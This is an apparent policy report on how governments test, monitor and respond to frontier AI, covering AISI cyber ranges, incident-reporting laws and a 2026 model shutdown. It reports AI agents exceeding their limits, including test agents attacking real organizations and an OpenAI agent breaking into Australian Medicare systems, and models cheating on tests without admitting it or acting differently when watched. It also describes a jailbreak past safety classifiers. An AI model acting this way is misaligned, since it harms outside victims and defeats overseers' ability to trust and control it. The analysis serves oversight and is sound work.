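Short tasks test one skill at a time, whereas a real attack on a company involves dozens of steps across many machines. To test whether a model can link these steps, AISI built two "cyber ranges", simulated networks for rehearsing attacks. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network with four subnets, or separate sections, according to TechInformed. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and has to complete 32 steps, from looking around to taking over the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

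Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the 32-step range, which it did in three of ten attempts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It could not complete the other range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in that range's ordinary office systems, so the result is weak evidence of its skill with the industrial ones.

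Anthropic then gave the institute a newer version of the same model, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. A government that tests only one version of a model may therefore overestimate how much it knows about the version that customers get, so an access agreement ought to cover later versions too.

Ten attempts are also too few for a precise estimate. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. If the two versions were equally good at The Last Ones, a gap as wide as three successes against six would still appear by chance more than a third of the time. Counting the steps completed in each attempt helps, because it distinguishes a failed attempt that reached step 28 from one that stopped at step 5.

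Rare successes are the bigger problem. Suppose a model can finish an attack once in 50 attempts. It would fail all ten of a tester's attempts about 82 percent of the time, and the tester might well report that it can't do it. A criminal who made 200 attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of about 98 percent. (This assumes that the attempts are independent and that no victim notices the failures, which is generous to the criminal.)

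### Why cheap tests understate what a model can do

A model's score depends heavily on elicitation, which means getting the model to perform as well as it can, partly by giving it tools. In its early cyber tests, AISI (2024) let models run Python programs, type commands and edit files, and for harder tasks it added the specialized software that human competitors use. Without these tools, a model that knows how to attack a system may have no way to do it.

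The rest depends mostly on how long the model may work. Models read and write text in tokens, which average somewhat less than a word, and testers usually cap the number of tokens per attempt to control costs. A hacking agent uses tokens to plan, type commands, read the results and correct its mistakes. If the cap stops it at step 20, testers record a failure, although the model might have finished with more tokens.

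AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, measured this effect by comparing the same models on the same tasks with small and large token budgets. About 8 percent of the short cyber tasks were solvable only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and no model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million. The Decoder gives the corresponding doubling times.

| Measurement | 2.5 million tokens per task | 50 million tokens per task |
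|---|---|---|
| Time horizon of the best models | about 2 hours | about 14 hours |
| Time horizon of one recent model | about 40 minutes | about 4 hours |
| Time for the horizon to double | 67 to 91 days | 40 to 50 days |

The last row is perhaps the most worrying for governments. Newer models make better use of a large budget than older ones, so a small cap understates both the rate of progress and each model's ability. AISI and the security company Irregular found the same pattern in an earlier experiment.

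The number of tokens a task needs grows with the time it would take a human. The researchers fitted a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. If the pattern held for network attacks, an attack that would take an expert 200 hours might need 150 to 300 million tokens. Tests with a fixed token cap cut off the longest tasks first, and those matter most for judging danger.

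Larger token budgets don't help on every task. On a public set of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. The gains are largest in areas like hacking and programming, where an agent can run something and see whether it worked. A low cap is also useful because it lets the institute compare new models with old ones on equal terms and keeps the best models from getting nearly everything right. But a regulator shouldn't use the capped score to decide whether a model is safe. Suppose a law restricted any model that could reliably complete eight-hour hacking tasks. On the institute's figures, today's best models would be well under the limit at 2.5 million tokens and well over it at 50 million.

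### Computing power, secure facilities and time

Cyber tests with large token budgets look inexpensive so far, although MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes the institute as saying that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". According to figures The Decoder took from AISI, one 100-million-token attempt at a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Ten attempts with Opus would cost about $850.

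The short tasks are affordable too. To compare open and closed models, AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. If every attempt used its full allowance at the Opus price, testing one model would cost about $740. At 50 million tokens per attempt, it would cost about $15,000. IFP puts the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so the 2.5 million token cap saves little compared with the cost of the staff who write the tasks and study the results.

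Total costs are higher because an agency has to test several versions of many models for several kinds of danger, and repeat each test while it looks for the best tools and prompts. The newest models may also cost much more per token. One recent model used up to a billion tokens on a test in which models rebuild existing software from scratch. AISI has released a program that stops a test once the estimate is precise enough, and it is trying to predict the results of expensive runs from cheap ones.

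Secure facilities are harder to buy. Testers remove a model's safeguards and ask it to attack chosen targets, so they need to be sure that it attacks nothing else. On 28 July 2026, during a routine cyber evaluation, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the institute's research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed that agents in the test had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. The testers had given the agents access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters. On 1 October, AISI described the security changes it had made since the incident and acknowledged that work remained.

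Cutting off the internet isn't enough. In an earlier experiment, AISI put an agent in an environment with almost no outside connection and asked it to learn what it could. The agent worked out the institute's name, the full name of the person running it and part of the layout of the institute's cloud systems. Isolation also makes a test less realistic, because real attackers can look things up online. A good facility would probably contain a convincing copy of part of the internet, which somebody would have to build and maintain. Some tests also draw on classified information about weapons or foreign hackers. CAISI's agreements allow for these tests, which require cleared staff and separate computers.

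The American scheme allows 30 days of access, which is the clearest public figure for how long all this takes. An earlier draft of the executive order allowed 90 days, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Thirty days is enough to run existing tests and study the results, as the institute's quick report on Mythos suggests. It is probably not enough to design and check tests for a danger nobody had prepared for, so the agency has to do its main preparation before it gets access.

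### What the results can prove

At the end of an evaluation, the testers report to the company and their own government, and sometimes to the public. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, poorly defended company networks once it had gained access. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones, because its test networks had no active defenders and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. The report also advised companies to install security updates, limit who can use each system and keep good logs, which is useful advice whatever the model's exact success rate.

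Tests are much better at proving that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. A model that completes a task has the ability to do it, but a model that fails may have the ability too if the testers chose the wrong tools or stopped too early. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) therefore treats a test result as a lower bound on ability. It also warns that results in one setting may not reliably predict results in another.

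Even a success can mislead if the model cheated. A model might pass a hacking test by exploiting a mistake in the set-up, without carrying out the intended attack. Every model that AISI checked for cheating had tried it. The models didn't reliably admit it when asked, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. Somebody therefore has to examine the records of what each model did, which they can't do without software because each attempt runs to tens of millions of tokens. Models also increasingly recognize when they are being tested, which makes good behavior in a test weaker evidence because they may behave differently elsewhere.

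Given these limits, a legal capacity condition could require a government to be able to search hard for specific dangers, such as a model's ability to help with network attacks, and to publish how hard it searched. It shouldn't require testers to certify that a model is safe, because no tests now available could justify that claim.

Hacking is also an unusually easy danger to test, because a computer can check whether an attack worked and a failed attempt in a simulation harms nobody. Checking a recipe for a pathogen in the same way would require laboratory work, so testers have to rely on expert judgment and indirect measures. The detailed cyber results are therefore a poor guide to how well governments can measure other dangers.

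### Executive Order 14409 and its unpublished framework

The American government's newer testing scheme, which the White House set up by executive order on 2 June 2026, deals only with hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified benchmarks to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at designing pathogens would apparently fall outside the scheme, although CAISI could still test it under its own agreements.

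A developer that chooses to take part can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. The government gets up to 30 days of access to the model before it goes to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government helps choose these partners, who can use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before the public gets it. The order also calls for protecting the developer's trade secrets during the tests.

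Officials had 60 days to work out the details in a framework. On 3 August the White House said it had met the deadline but would not say what the framework contained, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials went through it with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. Even allied governments didn't know whether they could qualify as trusted partners.

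Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the White House's decision not to publish its framework for evaluating AI models "baffling" and argued that rules for such an important technology shouldn't be both secret and voluntary, in a post quoted in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). The secrecy led to a lawsuit against federal agencies in early September, according to *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

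Some companies were already showing models to the government before release. OpenAI did this before launching GPT-5.6 in July, as did Google with a model built for cybersecurity. In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but didn't say which companies were participating (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). Without a list of participants, outsiders can't tell whether the government tested a given model thoroughly before release or didn't test it at all.

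### Should the NSA both set the standard and apply it?

The NSA's director helps set the threshold for a covered model and also decides which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside this process has the access and expertise to catch errors. The July findings on token budgets show how one could happen. If the NSA set the token cap in its tests too low, it would class dangerous models as ordinary. Outsiders would not see the cap, and a biased decision would be just as hard for them to detect.

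Governments have good reason to keep their tests secret. Companies could train their models on published tasks, deliberately or by accident, and high scores would then mean very little. The best tasks may also use software flaws that nobody has fixed yet, or methods that the NSA uses against foreign governments. As AISI argued in 2024, the ability to use secret information is one of the main reasons for a government to do its own testing.

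But these reasons apply only to the tasks, and perhaps to the exact threshold. They don't justify hiding who takes part, how long a review lasts, how a company can challenge a decision or what qualifies someone as a trusted partner. The White House could publish this information without revealing any of the tests. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that usually opposes regulation, also criticized the secrecy over participants and criteria.

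As a compromise, the Federation proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, assess models against the classified standard, while the agencies keep the final decision. These centers already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they don't depend on AI companies for money. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners. An extra assessor would take up some of the 30 days, though the Federation thinks this is manageable.

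This would be a partial improvement. The centers depend on government sponsors, mostly in the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. One center the Federation suggested, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, does its research for the NSA. Such a center might well catch a technical mistake, but it would be less likely to challenge a decision its sponsor badly wanted. Regular reports to the congressional intelligence committees would add a check from outside the executive branch.

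### The EU's legal right to test

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the EU AI Office can require a company to hand over documents. The Office must give a reason and a deadline, and a company that supplies misleading answers risks a fine. Under Article 92, the Office can evaluate a model itself and require access through the company's servers or by other technical means.

Article 92 also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to do the evaluation, so an office with only 36 people in its frontier unit can hire specialists for a single case. Those experts would still need suitable tasks, enough computing power and a secure place to work, which the legal right to access a company's systems does not provide.

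The Commission has been able to enforce both articles since 2 August 2026, but it doesn't appear to have announced any evaluation under Article 92. This isn't surprising so soon after the powers took effect, since the office would normally start with questions and try to reach an agreement. Companies may hand over a lot of information to avoid a formal case, so the power can have some effect without a test.

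The EU's procedure suits a model already on sale better than one due for release next month. The office has to request documents or wait for an alert from its scientific panel, then consult the member states' representatives, and then set a deadline for access. It does get early notice, since a company must tell the Commission within two weeks when a model's training passes 10²⁵ FLOP, or as soon as the company knows that it will. But it's less clear that the office could demand to test a model not yet offered in Europe. The British institute has no such powers, but it has tested far more models before release.

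### Who tests first?

The weakness of the British arrangement became clear in September 2026. On 9 September, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the institute. About two weeks later, news came that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from the British until American officials had checked them. The official explanation was "Because they're American companies" (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

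The American government had some reason to want access first. It has to protect American networks, and each additional tester slightly raises the chance that a dangerous model or its secrets will leak. A wait of a few days would do Britain little harm, but if American agencies used their full 30 days and the company released the model soon afterwards, the British might have almost no time to test it before the public got it. Both countries would also lose a second opinion, at a time when CAISI had stopped publishing its own assessments.

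On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had dropped the request. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), this meant that developers could share models with Britain "without running afoul" of the Trump administration. No known law had stopped the companies from refusing the request, but they presumably didn't want to anger a government that had forced two of Anthropic's models offline in June.

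The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the change and gave some of the credit to a summit of ministers and technology executives hosted by King Charles. He was "very confident" that Britain could test the latest models, but added that a country relying on other people's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

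He was right to be cautious, because a tester that relies on foreign companies' goodwill can lose access if a company changes its mind or its government objects, and a larger budget prevents neither. The institute lost the chance to find a problem in a new American model before customers did. It could still study models it already had, and on 28 September it published new findings on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It can also test open-weight models without anyone's permission once they are released.

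Britain could pass a law that made testing a condition of selling a model in the country. This would strengthen its position with the companies, though they might respond by releasing models in Britain later than elsewhere. Even with strong laws, Britain would need the White House's cooperation to get early access to American models, because British law has little power over an American company that is testing a model in California and hasn't yet offered it to anyone in Britain.

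## How does a government find out about serious AI incidents?

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and the government found out in September. Testing before release would not have helped, because the agent was internal and customers never used it. Governments mostly depend on companies to tell them about such incidents. California and the EU already require some reports, New York will from January 2027, and Britain has a bill before Parliament. None of these rules clearly covers what happened in Australia.

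### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent was researching medical spending when it got into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November. OpenAI's security staff had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face break-in in July prompted the review, and that the model reached four Australian government systems in all.

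On 10 September, OpenAI reported a flaw to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, by emailing an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff checked the inbox once a day, so nobody dealt with the email for almost 36 hours. After a weekend, the agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after the email arrived, and the public knew by 24 September.

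The breach went unnoticed for up to 55 days, OpenAI didn't disclose it for another 29, and the news took nine more days to reach the top of government. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation and give a detailed account, but it now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

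The harm seems to have been small. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent retrieved non-public files as well as public ones. But no personal Medicare information was known to have been accessed, according to the entry in the *Government of Australia* listing of the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of AI failures.

### What a reporting law has to settle

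A reporting law must first specify who reports. In the Australian case, OpenAI had the agent's logs, while Services Australia knew what was in the files. Each had only part of the information about the incident, which is a good reason to require reports from both the developer and the victim.

The law also has to define an incident. If it counts only deaths and large losses, officials will hear about few events, and too late to prevent the first disaster, but if it includes every near miss, they may get more reports than they can read. The choice is unusually hard for AI because companies run agents so many times. If one run in a million produced a near miss, a billion runs would produce a thousand reports.

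The length of a reporting deadline matters less than when it starts to run. A company usually can't explain an incident within a day or two, so a short deadline works best for a notice that only says the incident happened, with the explanation due later. OpenAI's reason for waiting in August would not have excused the delay under this two-stage rule.

Someone has to read incident reports at all hours, including nights and weekends, because an agent involved in an incident may still be running. Checking an inbox once a day is enough for tips about minor bugs. An investigator, preferably from outside the company, then has to establish the cause. The law also has to specify what gets published. Publishing a detailed report lets other companies learn from the incident, but it may also show criminals how to repeat the attack, and companies that expect embarrassment will look for reasons not to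 file.

### The rules in December 2026

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) | UK (Cyber Security and Resilience Bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duty since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Not yet law |
| Who reports | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Makers of the most advanced models | Providers of essential, digital and managed services |
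| First report due | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 24 hours, with a full report by 72 hours |
| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the financial regulator | EU AI Office | Regulators and the National Cyber Security Centre |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | £17 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, in the bill as introduced |
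| Who else is told | The public gets an anonymous yearly summary from 2027 | Reports are exempt from the public records law | No general duty to publish | Affected customers of some providers |

California's law requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to report a "critical safety incident". Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists three kinds. The first is unauthorized access to, or theft or alteration of, a model's weights (its parameters) that results in death or bodily injury. The second is loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", a term the law uses only for events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage to property.

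The statute's fourth kind of incident requires no injury. A company must report a model that deceives it to get around the company's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke the deception and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This is the closest any of the American rules comes to near-miss reporting, though the company decides whether the risk has materially risen.

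The definition of catastrophic risk in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) excludes lawful federal government activity, and information from a model if people could get it elsewhere in much the same form. The federal exception is understandable, since a state can't easily supervise the Pentagon, but it means that Californian officials may never hear about some of the most dangerous uses of AI.

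The reports are short. According to CounselStack's copy of the statute, they include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Members of the public can file reports too. LegiScan's *CA SB53* shows that large developers must also send the state confidential summaries of any catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models. If an agent never leaves the company's own test systems, officials may learn more about it from these summaries than from incident reports.

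If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, which also protects employees who report dangers (McGuireWoods, 2025). Every frontier developer has to report incidents, but the penalties apply only to those with yearly revenue above $500 million.

New York amended its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act to match most of California's wording. *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. The main difference is New York's 72-hour reporting deadline. *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (Chip Dispatch, 2026) gives the higher fine for repeat violations. On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce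 the act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

The two states may receive different reports about the same event, and neither has to share its reports with the other. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Keshav Narayan, 2026) proposes that New York share confidential reports with other states through a platform that financial regulators already have. This seems cheap and sensible, but it would still leave out CAISI, the federal testing center, which has more people able to interpret the reports than most states do.

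The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly, as one that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Makers of the most advanced general-purpose models must report these incidents "without undue delay".

The Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily sign to show they comply with the Act, sets specific deadlines for reporting. A company that signs has two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for the other harms. The deadline is counted from when the company learns that its model was involved, and the company must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. It must update an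 unresolved report at least every four weeks and send a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. Its reports should also include any pattern of related near misses it has found, but a near miss on its own doesn't require a report.

The EU's fines are also much larger. For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, a 3 percent fine is $600 million, 600 times California's maximum for one violation. A million dollars is unlikely to influence a company of that size much, though the lawsuit and publicity might.

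Britain's bill covers cybersecurity in general, and its reporting duty falls mostly on the victims of attacks. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) explains that digital service providers, managed service providers and data center operators would also have to warn affected customers after filing a full report. The bill covers significant incidents that compromise a system's security even if they haven't yet disrupted a service, which helps catch quiet intrusions. In September the government widened the reporting test further by changing the data that providers must consider (Howse, 2026, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*).

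### Would any law have required a report?

The four sets of rules give the following results for the Medicare breach. The first three deadlines count from 12 August, the latest date OpenAI could have discovered the breach. For Britain, the example assumes that the victim was a British provider covered by the bill and learned of the breach on 11 September, the day Services Australia did.

| Rule | Did it require a report? | Deadline if it had |
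|---|---|---|
| California | Probably not, because nobody was hurt | 27 August |
| New York | No, because it was not in force and has nearly the same definition | 15 August |
| EU Code of Practice | Possibly, as a serious cybersecurity breach | 17 August |
| UK bill | Not from OpenAI, but probably from the victim | 12 September |

Under California's SB 53, the only incident category that might fit is deceiving the developer. The agent got past an Australian agency's defenses, but there is no public sign that it deceived OpenAI. Even if it had, OpenAI would have had to report the incident only to California's emergency office, since SB 53 does not require companies to notify victims.

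The EU Code, which OpenAI has signed, comes closest to requiring a report. The Code sets a deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches, but the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident requires one of four listed harms, and reading some statistics files may not amount to any of them. The Act's duties also apply to models that a company has put on the European market, and an internal agent without the usual safeguards may or may not count as a version of such a model. A court may have to decide, but the EU AI Office could save time by publishing its interpretation first.

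The Hugging Face break-in should be an easier case because it happened in July, OpenAI disclosed it the same month, and Hugging Face has a large office in Paris. If it counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, OpenAI had to report it to the EU AI Office within five days of learning that its models were involved. Brando Benifei complained that the EU heard of the break-in from a blog post, which suggests that OpenAI had not reported it first. The office could not yet fine anyone, so OpenAI risked little by not reporting it. California and New York did not require a report because, as in the Medicare case, nobody was injured.

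A third case was the incident in the British institute's own testing, which its staff noticed on 28 July and had disclosed by 1 October. Reporting laws for frontier developers would not have applied to the institute, because it tests models that other people build. The companies that supplied the models might have had a duty to report the incident in the EU once they knew about it. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) refers to a series of cases in which models hacked outside organizations during testing, and links to one at Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia. A law that covered only developers would miss some of these cases, so the duty to report should probably fall on whoever is running the agent.

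The number of reports companies have filed is not public. California keeps the reports confidential and will publish its first anonymized summary in 2027. If the summary shows no critical safety incidents in 2026, it will be consistent with the law but give a misleading picture of that year. Neither California nor the EU appears to have fined anyone for failing to report an AI incident.

Australia had no AI incident law. Its government responded with a taskforce and a rapid review by its agencies, and now plans an AI safety law for 2027, according to Information Age. If the new law copied California's definition, OpenAI could do the same thing again and still not have to report it.

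### What aviation learned from near misses

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Its crew had misunderstood an ambiguous clearance from air traffic control. About six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

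The FAA set up a national program for reporting aviation safety problems in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, began collecting the reports instead. NASA removes names before it shares the reports. A pilot who reports within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation, but not for a crime or an accident. The system now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

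A different body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents. It has a staff of about 400 and no power to regulate airlines. It looks for causes, and American law bars the use of its conclusions in lawsuits for damages, which makes it easier for companies to cooperate. The board has issued more than 15,000 safety recommendations since 1967, and the recipients have adopted over 80 percent of them. Under international rules, investigators should produce a preliminary report within 30 days and, if possible, a final one within a year.

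Between 1998 and 2008, the risk of dying on an American commercial flight fell by about 83 percent. The government and the airlines achieved this partly by studying incident data together. Better training and cockpit systems that warn of nearby terrain also helped, and nobody can say exactly how much of the improvement came from incident reporting.

AI regulators could copy the practice of having one body receive companies' reports of their own mistakes and another impose penalties. California does this to some extent, since its emergency office receives reports and its attorney general enforces the law. The EU AI Office does both jobs, which gives companies some reason not to report near misses. CAISI and the British institute would be better suited to receive confidential reports because neither can issue fines. Confidentiality should end when someone else has been harmed. The Medicare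 breach, for example, harmed Services Australia, which needed to know at once.

Aviation differs from AI in several ways that matter for incident reporting. Tens of thousands of pilots can report anonymously, but only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, so readers could often guess which one an anonymous summary described. Pilots also report their own mistakes, whereas an AI engineer who reports a mistake may expose an employer's trade secrets and lose their job for it. Lessons about a type of aircraft stay useful because it flies for decades, while an AI company may replace a model within months.

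A public report on how an AI agent broke into a network might help someone do the same, whereas publishing the cause of an air crash doesn't help anyone cause another. But people investigating AI incidents could often learn more than air crash investigators do, because a company can record everything an agent does and run the same model again under the same conditions. This depends on the company keeping the records and handing them over.

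### Incidents that nobody notices

Neither OpenAI nor Services Australia noticed the Medicare breach for weeks, whereas a crashed airliner is hard to overlook. The reporting deadline in each of these laws runs from when somebody becomes aware of the incident. Most of the 84-day wait for a report came before any such deadline would have started, so New York's 72-hour limit would have cut the wait to about 58 days and California's 15-day limit would have cut it to 70.

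Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks made this objection to Britain's plans, telling Muncaster that mandatory reporting will have an impact only with "proper oversight of what agents are doing at runtime". Her company sells security software, so she has a commercial interest in this argument, but the dates support it.

A reporting duty on its own can make detection worse by discouraging companies from looking for incidents. A company that watches its agents closely finds more incidents, files more reports and gets more bad publicity than a careless rival. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by requiring companies to log and monitor their agents, and by counting the reporting deadline from when a competent company would have noticed the incident. The deadline rule is harder to enforce, because an investigator would have to judge what the company's staff should have seen among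 billions of runs.

Officials can also look for incidents without relying on the company's own searches. California's channel for reports from the public and its whistleblower protections could help, as could auditors who examine a random sample of agent logs. A thorough investigation of one incident may also turn up others, as happened in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI searched its past records voluntarily, but a regulator could require every developer to run a similar search after a serious incident at any one of them.

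### Britain's plan to respond

Britain is considering both a near-miss rule and a specialist team. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament on 12 October that when an agent acts beyond its instructions, the government has to find out quickly what went wrong, contain the danger and support those affected. The National Cyber Security Centre, the AI Security Institute and the department for digital policy are working out how to do this. The government is considering a specialist team because an incident involving agents could unfold "quicker and wider" than the emergencies governments normally plan for, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

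Judging by the Medicare emails, such a team would need someone on duty at all hours, a named contact at each AI company, and people who can read an agent's logs. It would also need a way to make the company preserve those logs and stop the agent. Officials would sometimes have to decide whether to order a model off the market. Exercises could test these arrangements before a real incident.

Narayan has announced the AI incidents team, but his statement to Parliament gave no budget, headcount or start date. In a speech the same day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), he recalled that Britain's early factory laws achieved little because the state couldn't enforce them. Parliament then created an inspectorate in 1833, he said, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. He called this a modest beginning and insufficient to the challenge.

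On 19 October the UK government tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would help it learn how AI cybersecurity incidents happen and prevent repeats. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the government also wants to limit international information sharing to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Australia and the United States. This would exclude Japan, South Korea and India, which have their own AI safety institutes.

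Critics think the new powers go too far. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads a clause tabled that week as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. The law needs some foreign reach to be useful, because an AI agent that breaks into a British hospital will most likely be running in an American data center. The stronger objection is that ministers would have too much discretion. Parliament could limit the power to cases with a British victim or a serious risk of one, and officials could still investigate an incident like the Medicare breach.

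The government hasn't settled who would investigate. The AI Security Institute has the best skills, but it had an incident in July, and a company embarrassed by a finding could withdraw the institute's early access to its models. A small, separate board that borrowed the institute's specialists would be more independent, as long as it used other people when the institute's own tests were at fault.

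The bill returns to the House of Lords on 7 December. Even if it passes soon, the detailed AI rules will have to wait for secondary legislation and a consultation with industry.

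## Can a government halt a deployed model, and what happened when one did?

A government that can't stop a model can do little with what it learns from tests and accident reports. On a Friday afternoon in June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter, and by late evening the company had switched off its two newest models for customers worldwide. The controls lasted 18 days. Officials acted quickly, but they used a law that Congress wrote to control exports, and they gave no public account of their evidence at the time.

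### From release to shutdown

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model. Mythos 5 went to a few trusted organizations that use it to find and fix software flaws. Fable 5 went on general sale with stronger safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block requests that look like hacking. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that someone who got slightly past them would still be far from anything dangerous.

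Before the launch, American and British officials, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of forbidden abilities. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes a source close to the company as saying that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and that nobody objected.

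On Thursday evening Amazon called administration officials about a report describing how its researchers had jailbroken the new model. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate. At least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning.

Accounts of that Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #2*, relays Anthropic's claim that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was available 75 minutes after officials asked for him, and points out that the White House had waited overnight before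 trying to reach him.

In the letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to either model, anywhere in the world, without a license from his department. He threatened civil and criminal penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's report. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it turned the models off for everyone. Users had lost Fable by about 10 p.m., roughly a day after Amazon's first call.

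### How serious was the jailbreak?

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, gave the government's account on X the next day. He said that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak in the guardrails separating Fable from the unrestricted model, and that Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw Fable. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* quotes him as saying that the administration then imposed the controls "reluctantly". According to Rozenshtein, Sacks also said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

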